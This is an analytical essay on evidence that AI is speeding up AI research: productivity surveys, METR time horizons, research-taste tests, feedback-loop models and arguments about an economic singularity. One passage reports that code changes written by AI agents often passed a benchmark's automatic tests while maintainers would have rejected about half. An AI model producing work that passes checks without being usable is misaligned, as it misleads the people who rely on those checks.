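Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that the figure implies each researcher's output has more than doubled. Suppose coding and the other parts of research combine as labour and compute do in the earlier formula with ρ = 0, and that coding has a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or exactly 2. A higher weight for coding would give a larger gain. But the argument depends on a line of code being as useful as before, and AI makes it easy to write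 code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Staff estimates are more direct but less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers were really working only about 1.55 times as fast. By October, staff who answered informal polls with emoji reactions estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

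Individuals could be working twelve times as fast while the company's overall progress only doubles, because training runs and experiments still take time and compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast to double overall progress. The two numbers are close, but they only weakly support each other, since Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and the polls were a poor measure of the speed-up.

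### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

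So the developers were wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect, even after doing the work. One possible reason is that waiting for an AI system and correcting its output feels easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. The trial is weak evidence about today's AI, which is far better than the AI the developers used, but it shows that people can't reliably judge by feel how much time a tool saves them.

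METR later repeated the trial with newer tools, and the new data point towards a speed-up (METR, 2026). With AI, returning developers took about 18% less time on tasks and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result ruled out no effect. These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. This kind of trial could best measure AI's value, but it gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

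Surveys can also be too reassuring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR found the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since.

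### Longer and longer tasks

Time horizons measure what AI can do without relying on people's impressions. METR gives people and models the same tasks and records how long skilled people take. It then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the rate is 50%. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

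For years, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts its more recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, so it now doubles every three to four months. In Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that.

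Some of these doublings are more impressive than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

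Much of the rise from four minutes to an hour and a half falls in the easy range, where the horizon doubled about every 2.7 months. The next rise, to 12 hours, lies entirely above that range, and the horizon still doubled about every four months. So the easy range alone does not explain the faster trend.

The latest estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. METR had too few long tasks, and for many of them it had to estimate how long people would take.

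*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 20 update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. This suggests that the trend is real but covers only part of research.

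Even in coding, AI agents' work can pass automatic tests and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code changes written by AI agents that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the changes.

Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have trained models specifically for these fields, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another measure, a set of machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, though it had little early data for comparison. Longer time horizons show that AI has become more useful to AI researchers, but not whether AI caused the improvement, because more reinforcement learning would produce the same curve.

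### Can AI decide what is worth trying?

AI is already excellent at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

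Claude has also carried out a project with a less rigid plan. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the strong model learned from the weaker one and what it could learn from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

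The evidence on choosing between research ideas is more mixed. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew the conclusions, so the test separated the choice of experiments from coding skill. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

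*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, points the other way. In August, they asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the November results don't show that models had got worse, but the gap between guessing and 77% is far too large to be luck.

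The results may conflict because the tests differ. In *TasteVal*, the model sees results as it works and can recover from a bad choice by running another experiment. In *TASTE*, it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* also measures success differently, by agreement with experts, who may sometimes prefer the worse idea. Models could therefore be good at working through a problem by experiment but still poor at judging which problems are worth working on.

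METR's November update supports this reading. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Anthropic's own evidence is more favourable, but it comes from an easier comparison. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their answers with the human choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% score doesn't show that the model usually has better judgement than researchers, and the rise between models is more informative than either score.

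Of these results, *TasteVal* bears most directly on the compute bottleneck. On those eight tasks, a company using the model's choices could learn as much as it would with 2.3 times as many chips and the choices from the best human attempt. The results of *TASTE* and METR's test-design task suggest that people are still needed to set the direction of research, which would limit automation even if each experiment needed much less compute.

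### Are there more discoveries?

If AI makes research faster, the results should eventually appear outside AI companies. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records are useful because AI companies can't redact them. They also count results, while lines of code and hours saved measure only the work that goes into them.

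A rise in discoveries can have several causes. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to find and fix them. This shows that AI can search existing software on an enormous scale, but it is little evidence of whether AI can find better ways to train models. Simple counts also give a minor trick the same weight as a major breakthrough.

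The record of new algorithms is the most relevant to AI research but probably the least complete, because companies keep their most valuable methods secret. Public contests partly avoid this problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model in the least time, and METR has sorted the improvements by whether they came from people or AI agents. Repeating this sorting every few months would show whether the agents' share was growing and whether records were falling faster. It would not show whether the same improvements worked in large models, which only a company with enough chips can test.

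## Is the feedback now strong enough to sustain itself?

AI has probably helped Anthropic double its pace of improvement, but that does not show that each improvement now brings the next one sooner without outside help. The most detailed public estimate, from September 2026, put the strength of the feedback at roughly 0.6, and acceleration sustains itself only above 1. Reasonable changes to the estimate's inputs can move it above 1 or far below 0.6.

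### Speed alone proves little

Acceleration sustains itself only if it would continue with the same researchers, chips and budget. Acceleration from a single boost would not. Suppose a new coding tool doubles every researcher's output and then never improves. Progress doubles at first, but researchers also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. In the Jones model with λ and β both equal to 1, and with research inputs that keep tripling every year, the pace falls to 1.4 times its old level after six months and 1.2 times after a year. The boost fades more slowly if the exponents are smaller. Someone plotting progress in the first few months could mistake the boost for the start of an explosion.

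Models that reason at length may have been a boost of this kind. Epoch AI found that they brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can have that effect even if AI does none of the research.

Rising budgets can also be mistaken for feedback. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most each used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer and over $7,000 by the end of August. If research sped up over those months, part of the gain came from spending, which can't keep rising sevenfold every few months.

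Feedback can become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone notices. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that a loop that has only just begun to amplify its own gains looks much like ordinary progress, while a company with enough money can move fast even though each gain leads to a smaller one. In his model, extra compute or staff speeds up progress without changing whether each gain leads to a larger or smaller one. A useful test therefore has to measure how much each improvement contributes to the next.

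### Three numbers to multiply

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once round the loop and measure three responses:

- the return to research, r, which is how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises
- the response of research effort when AI models become more capable
- the response of capability when algorithms become more efficient

All three are elasticities, so their product is the strength of the whole loop. Acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1, but if it is below 1, growth in staff, chips or money has to make up the difference.

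They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of training compute has come with about 4.5 more points on the index, which is an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula's units. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

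There is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they worked out how large the response would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

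Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a compounding gain of 9% a point, so the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

To see what 0.6 means, suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. Models gain 4.5 points, which raises research effort about 1.5-fold. But when r is 1, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. The next doubling will therefore take longer unless the company also hires people and buys chips.

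### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues calculated only the first row of the table below. The other rows apply their formula to different growth rates.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Product if the gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |
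| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |

Ho's best guess is that efficiency grew tenfold. If that is right and research effort still grew threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% and the feedback loop meets it. But research effort may have grown more than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute running internal coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. They left this out because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the share was to begin with.

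The 9% is just as uncertain. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only what people produce, while research effort includes the compute used for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, quadrupling labour alone only doubles research effort, which lowers the 9% to about 4% a point and the product to about 0.3.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on the current value. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would be 19% a point, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to rise because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that the value has risen recently.

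Company accounts could provide a separate check, but no company has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI. Older estimates imply that making a model one point better helps its user about as much as having 15–30% more computing power to run it. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share spent on running AI. At 30%, Anthropic would reach the 15% threshold only if running AI took up half of its research budget. At 15%, it would need the entire budget. The 15–30% range combines two studies that used different tasks and older models, but the check suggests that running AI would have to become one of the largest costs of research before the loop could sustain itself at r = 1.

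The figure of 6.5 could also be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability eventually stops rising without more training compute, however good the algorithms get. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Without more chips, people or AI systems might instead look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

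In Burtsev's model, improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single company is. Suppose two companies each have an internal loop with a strength of 0.6, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements. Their combined loop has a strength of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. The 0.5 may be too high, since companies guard their best methods, but a test of one company alone could miss this effect.

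### Growth spurts

A loop that passes the test today can fail it a few months later. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose the product is 1.2 and the part that AI can improve uses half of the compute. Once AI has made that part four times as efficient, it uses only a fifth of the total, so further gains there hardly matter. The product falls at least in proportion, to 0.48 or less, and the spurt ends, although training as a whole has become 1.6 times as efficient.

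AI seems most likely to help where a computer can check the result without much computation, such as making a model run faster, and least likely to help with new designs that only a large training run can test. A METR experiment from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, shows how such gains can run out. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains had roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour held up much better, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' curve came from a single run on one small problem, and models have improved since, so it is a poor guide to when gains might run out.

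A spurt could still matter a great deal if it lasted long enough for AI to learn to improve the remaining parts. Burtsev similarly argues that feedback can be strong until a research approach is nearly exhausted, and that a major discovery can then open up a new one.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more.

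AI progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all of the extra progress, so they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of Cotra's range. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

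Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in each other's way. If AI keeps speeding up the people who improve it, the gains could compound, and she says a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's assumptions also imply that doubling the pace of progress again would be much harder. Reaching four times the old overall pace would require algorithms to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as before, which would take 30 to 50 times the original labour. That is about five times what the first doubling required, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Her formula also puts no ceiling on what labour can do with limited compute. If ρ is −0.2 instead of 0, the labour needed for the fourfold pace rises to between 75 and 180 times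 the original.

AI might be able to supply that much. Anthropic staff estimated that AI sped up their work fourfold in March and about twelvefold in October. At that rate, a further fivefold rise would take only ten months. But self-reports like these are weak evidence.

A tenfold speed-up also doesn't show that the loop passes Cunningham and colleagues' test, which depends on how much each new point of capability adds. If labour and compute are equally important, ten times the labour raises research effort about 3.2-fold. To average 15% a point, that whole gain would have to come from seven or eight points of progress, about half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If the return to research is 2.1, as in the second row of the table, the gain could be spread over 16 points. Cotra's inference is therefore good evidence that AI has become very useful to researchers, if METR's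 estimate is right, but weaker evidence that the feedback can sustain itself.

Passing the test also does not guarantee an explosion within a year, because each round of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If each generation takes three months and multiplies the previous gain by 1.2, an initial advantage only about doubles in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but worries that some people are overreacting to METR's result, since small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates greatly.

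### The case that returns are diminishing

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas a product of 0.6 implies that it would have to be only 1.7 times as strong.

Uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers is large enough to explain the difference. If the speed-up is 1.55-fold, as Redwood Research guesses, rather than fourfold, the product drops to 0.18 and the loop is five to six times too weak to sustain itself. If labour is also only half of research effort, the loop is about eleven times too weak. Naam's range was therefore defensible for the first half of 2026.

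Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, that steady progress takes exponentially more resources, and that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest. He published this on September 27, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. The doubled pace METR found is still not runaway acceleration, but it is a definite change, and anyone who makes Naam's case now has to explain it. One possible explanation is the one-off gain from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist proposed.

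Naam's argument about resources is better supported, since OpenAI's spending on agents is rising. But progress could still accelerate if AI labour grows faster than costs. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent a further speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks covers the next year. The supporting analysis is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had good evidence that returns are strong or just lacked evidence that they are weak.

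Patel answers the claim that real research is too hard for AI. Models now solve famous problems in mathematics through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, although there is little sign that they can ask deep new questions. That is a serious shortcoming in mathematics, where understanding is the goal, but AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work. Patel cites an AI researcher who believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because attention, one of its main ingredients, was already known. If many such combinations of known ideas remain undiscovered, AI could find them without brilliant judgement. AI appears to be taking on more of this work. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude was leading over 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. But the levelling-off in METR's NanoGPT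 experiment is a reason to doubt that many are left to find.

Neither Naam nor Lambert expects AI progress to stall. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert accepts that AI improves itself and predicts a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. Naam expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology has, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

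### Which measurements would decide it?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides the feedback into two channels. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if the returns in both channels are above 1, so those returns are the missing figures that matter most.

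The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier. For capability, the paper starts from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks METR used. If research work is distributed across task lengths in the same way, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. The paper attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and estimates returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

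The calculation is probably too optimistic because it assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon. But choosing between two research ideas may take a person ten minutes and still be beyond the model. Both estimates are also very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both channels passed in 49%. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out experiment compute, which may be the tightest limit. The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Efficiency was the weaker channel in 80% of them. Knowing efficiency's growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Practically no simulation produced self-sustaining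 acceleration when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth.

The most valuable thing AI companies could publish is therefore how quickly the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability is falling. The returns estimate of 1.07 is based on staff as the only research input. If total research effort grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same efficiency estimate gives returns of 0.84.

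Companies would therefore also have to disclose how fast their research inputs are growing, above all the compute that runs AI researchers, for which there are no public data. As an easy supplement, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Summer 2026 would be a good period to examine because spending on agents rose so sharply then. If the cost of running a model of fixed ability fell no faster afterwards than before, even once new methods had had time to reach finished models, Naam's reading would look much stronger. If the cost fell faster than growth in all research inputs could explain, and kept doing so over several generations of models, the evidence would favour Cotra's reading.

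## Would faster AI research transform the rest of the economy?

Even if the feedback inside AI companies became self-sustaining, a singularity would still require the gains to spread beyond AI research, which is the reach assumption. So far they have spread slowly. Most executives say AI has not yet changed their company's productivity, and its effect on national statistics is small or disputed. The reasons to expect larger effects come mainly from the long history of economic growth and from models in which growth in AI research, chip-making and the wider economy each speeds up the others.

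### Growth has sped up before

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, but actual output was doubling only about every 15 years, which Hanson attributed to a slow changeover from farming. In the model, each switch made growth roughly 150 to 250 times as fast.

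Another jump of that size would produce an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This estimate is much less precise than it looks, because it rests on a handful of past transitions. A second version of the model, which fits the data almost as well, gives a doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. The same reasoning puts the next jump in 1976 or 1996, assuming the industrial period multiplies output as much as the earlier periods did. The past transitions are good evidence that growth can jump, but they are a poor basis for predicting when it will.

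Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one continuously accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the equation is:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here *y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how much a larger economy speeds up its own growth. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last. Output in Roodman's model therefore becomes infinite in finite time, with a median date of 2047.

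This curve fits the last century badly. In the simplified equation, the time left before blow-up is 1/(B × growth rate). For a blow-up in 2047, world output would have needed to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output had taken 19 years to double, a growth rate of less than 4% a year. Heinz von Foerster's population model had the same mathematical form, and its predicted doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed.

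The most likely explanation for the break is that people stopped having more children as output grew. For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which led to more food. As countries became rich, families got smaller. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change, together with standard growth theory, explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of output per person in the richest countries over the last 150 years. AI could restore the feedback loop, because extra output can buy chips that run AI workers. Davidson calls growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years.

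The population explanation has a weakness. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at an average of 1.7%. He knows of no simple theory that explains this steadiness, and suspects the world economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries. Growth could speed up again, or collapse if it destroyed a natural resource it depends on.

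*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that in modern data, total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If so, its growth rate halves by the time productivity has doubled. Extrapolating from this data therefore predicts a gentle slowdown, while extrapolating from the last 10,000 years predicts another acceleration. Which forecast is better depends on whether AI changes how the economy grows, and we can't learn that from past growth.

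### Six tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that such a change had begun. The tests come from a model in which information technology gradually replaces other inputs. The model's outcome depends on how easily it can replace them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same measure used for labour and compute in AI research.

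In a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes a typical run in which labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and σ is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, plentiful capital can replace scarce labour without limit. Capital's share of income gradually rises, and economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays the same. The process is slow at first. If effective capital grew only by that 10% a year relative to labour, capital's share would take about 150 years to rise from a third to nine-tenths, though reinvestment would shorten this.

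The model implies six trends that should be visible well before a singularity.

| Expected trend | Reason | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Improving capital accounts for more and more of production | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Machines replace labour as they improve | It was rising, but slowly |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Information technology spreads through all equipment | Outside computing, prices were falling only slowly |
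| The capital stock grows faster than output | Cheap, productive capital attracts investment | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | It is the fastest-improving kind | Its share was rising, but would take over a century to dominate |
| Wages grow faster | Each worker has far more capital to work with | Wage growth was slowing |

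Three of the six trends were moving away from a singularity, and the other three were moving toward one slowly. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, says Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100. That was a fair reading of the data at the time, but the data end before companies began to use language models. The tests also assume that AI would spread through the economy gradually. If AI remained a minor input until it could do most jobs and then spread within a few years, all six tests could come out negative until shortly before it spread.

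Nobody seems to have rerun the full set with 2026 data. The closest substitute is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which uses different indicators. One is the real interest rate on safe loans. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so lenders will demand more interest. Another is the share of a good's price that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. For chips or robots, a share near 100% would mean that machines were making machines with hardly any human help. The lab also tracks energy use, because even efficient automation would need a lot of power if it grew fast.

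One of Nordhaus's tests may now need to be interpreted differently. His model predicts that capital will get cheaper, and the cost of renting computing power fell by about 30% a year for a long time. But in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported in spring 2026 that this cost had risen 30% in four months. He sees the rise as a possible sign of acceleration, because an hour on a chip is worth more when the chip can do the work of a well-paid person. Nordhaus's prediction and Todd's interpretation are compatible if the price of a chip-hour rises while the price of each completed task falls, so a rerun of the test should measure the cost of useful work.

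### Why progress could stay narrow

AI research could accelerate without showing up in any of these statistics, because the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, such as skill at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition under which broad capabilities, the ones that raise economic output, accelerate too. The condition depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which broad capabilities improve when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the pass-through stays constant, broad capabilities accelerate whenever the algorithms do. If it shrinks, the rate at which it shrinks is subtracted from the strength of the loop, and broad capabilities accelerate only if the result is above 1. For example, if the loop has a strength of 1.2 and every 1% gain in efficiency reduces the pass-through by 0.3%, the result is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithms then improve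 faster and faster, while the abilities that matter to most employers improve without accelerating.

The way companies now train models could weaken the effect of faster AI research on the rest of the economy. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. That method doesn't suit a business plan, a lesson or a building design, where good judgement often rests on experience that nobody has written down.

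Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to AI agents that had not seen the papers. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning an approach that had clearly failed. If narrow skills don't carry over even to the less checkable parts of the same job, we should not expect them to carry over automatically to nursing or construction.

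Spillovers remain possible. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would help most in fields where data are scarce and feedback is slow. A narrow acceleration could then suddenly become broad, and the widening gap between the two kinds of capability would not have helped anyone predict it.

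Physical work adds delays that greater intelligence can't remove. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

However, delays limit progress less than they first appear to. A drug might take twelve years to develop, eight of them in trials and official review. If AI made everything else instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast. But if better design also raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same trials would yield five times as many medicines, though the first would still take eight years to arrive.

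### Invention, application and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge.

They argue that forecasters confuse several steps that run at different speeds. The first is invention, such as a better language model. Next, companies turn the invention into products reliable enough for a particular job. People and organisations then have to adopt the products and, finally, change their habits, contracts and rules to make good use of them. Faster AI research directly speeds up only the first step.

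Electric power is the standard example. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest in work where mistakes can kill, because developers have to collect evidence of safety gradually from actual use. Self-driving cars have spread city by city for this reason.

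They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. One survey they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are old, and AI agents now work for hours by themselves, but it is still useful to distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it, because many people can try a tool without changing how their employers operate.

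In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI soon taking over AI research. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if companies developed and deployed them in the near future. This concession makes the argument about adoption depend on what AI can do. The history of electricity is a good guide if people still have to fit AI into each workplace, but a much weaker one if AI can do that itself.

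### What companies and countries report

The clearest evidence for slow adoption is a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year, and output by 0.8%. Because output would grow less than productivity, these forecasts imply slightly fewer hours of work.

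These answers seem to conflict with what individuals say. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such estimates are often too high, but both reports could be true. If technical staff account for 5% of a company's wage bill and AI doubles what each of them produces, the company can save at most 2.5% of its wages. An executive could easily miss that among normal business fluctuations. The survey also covers the past three years, and AI agents were far weaker for most of that time than they are now.

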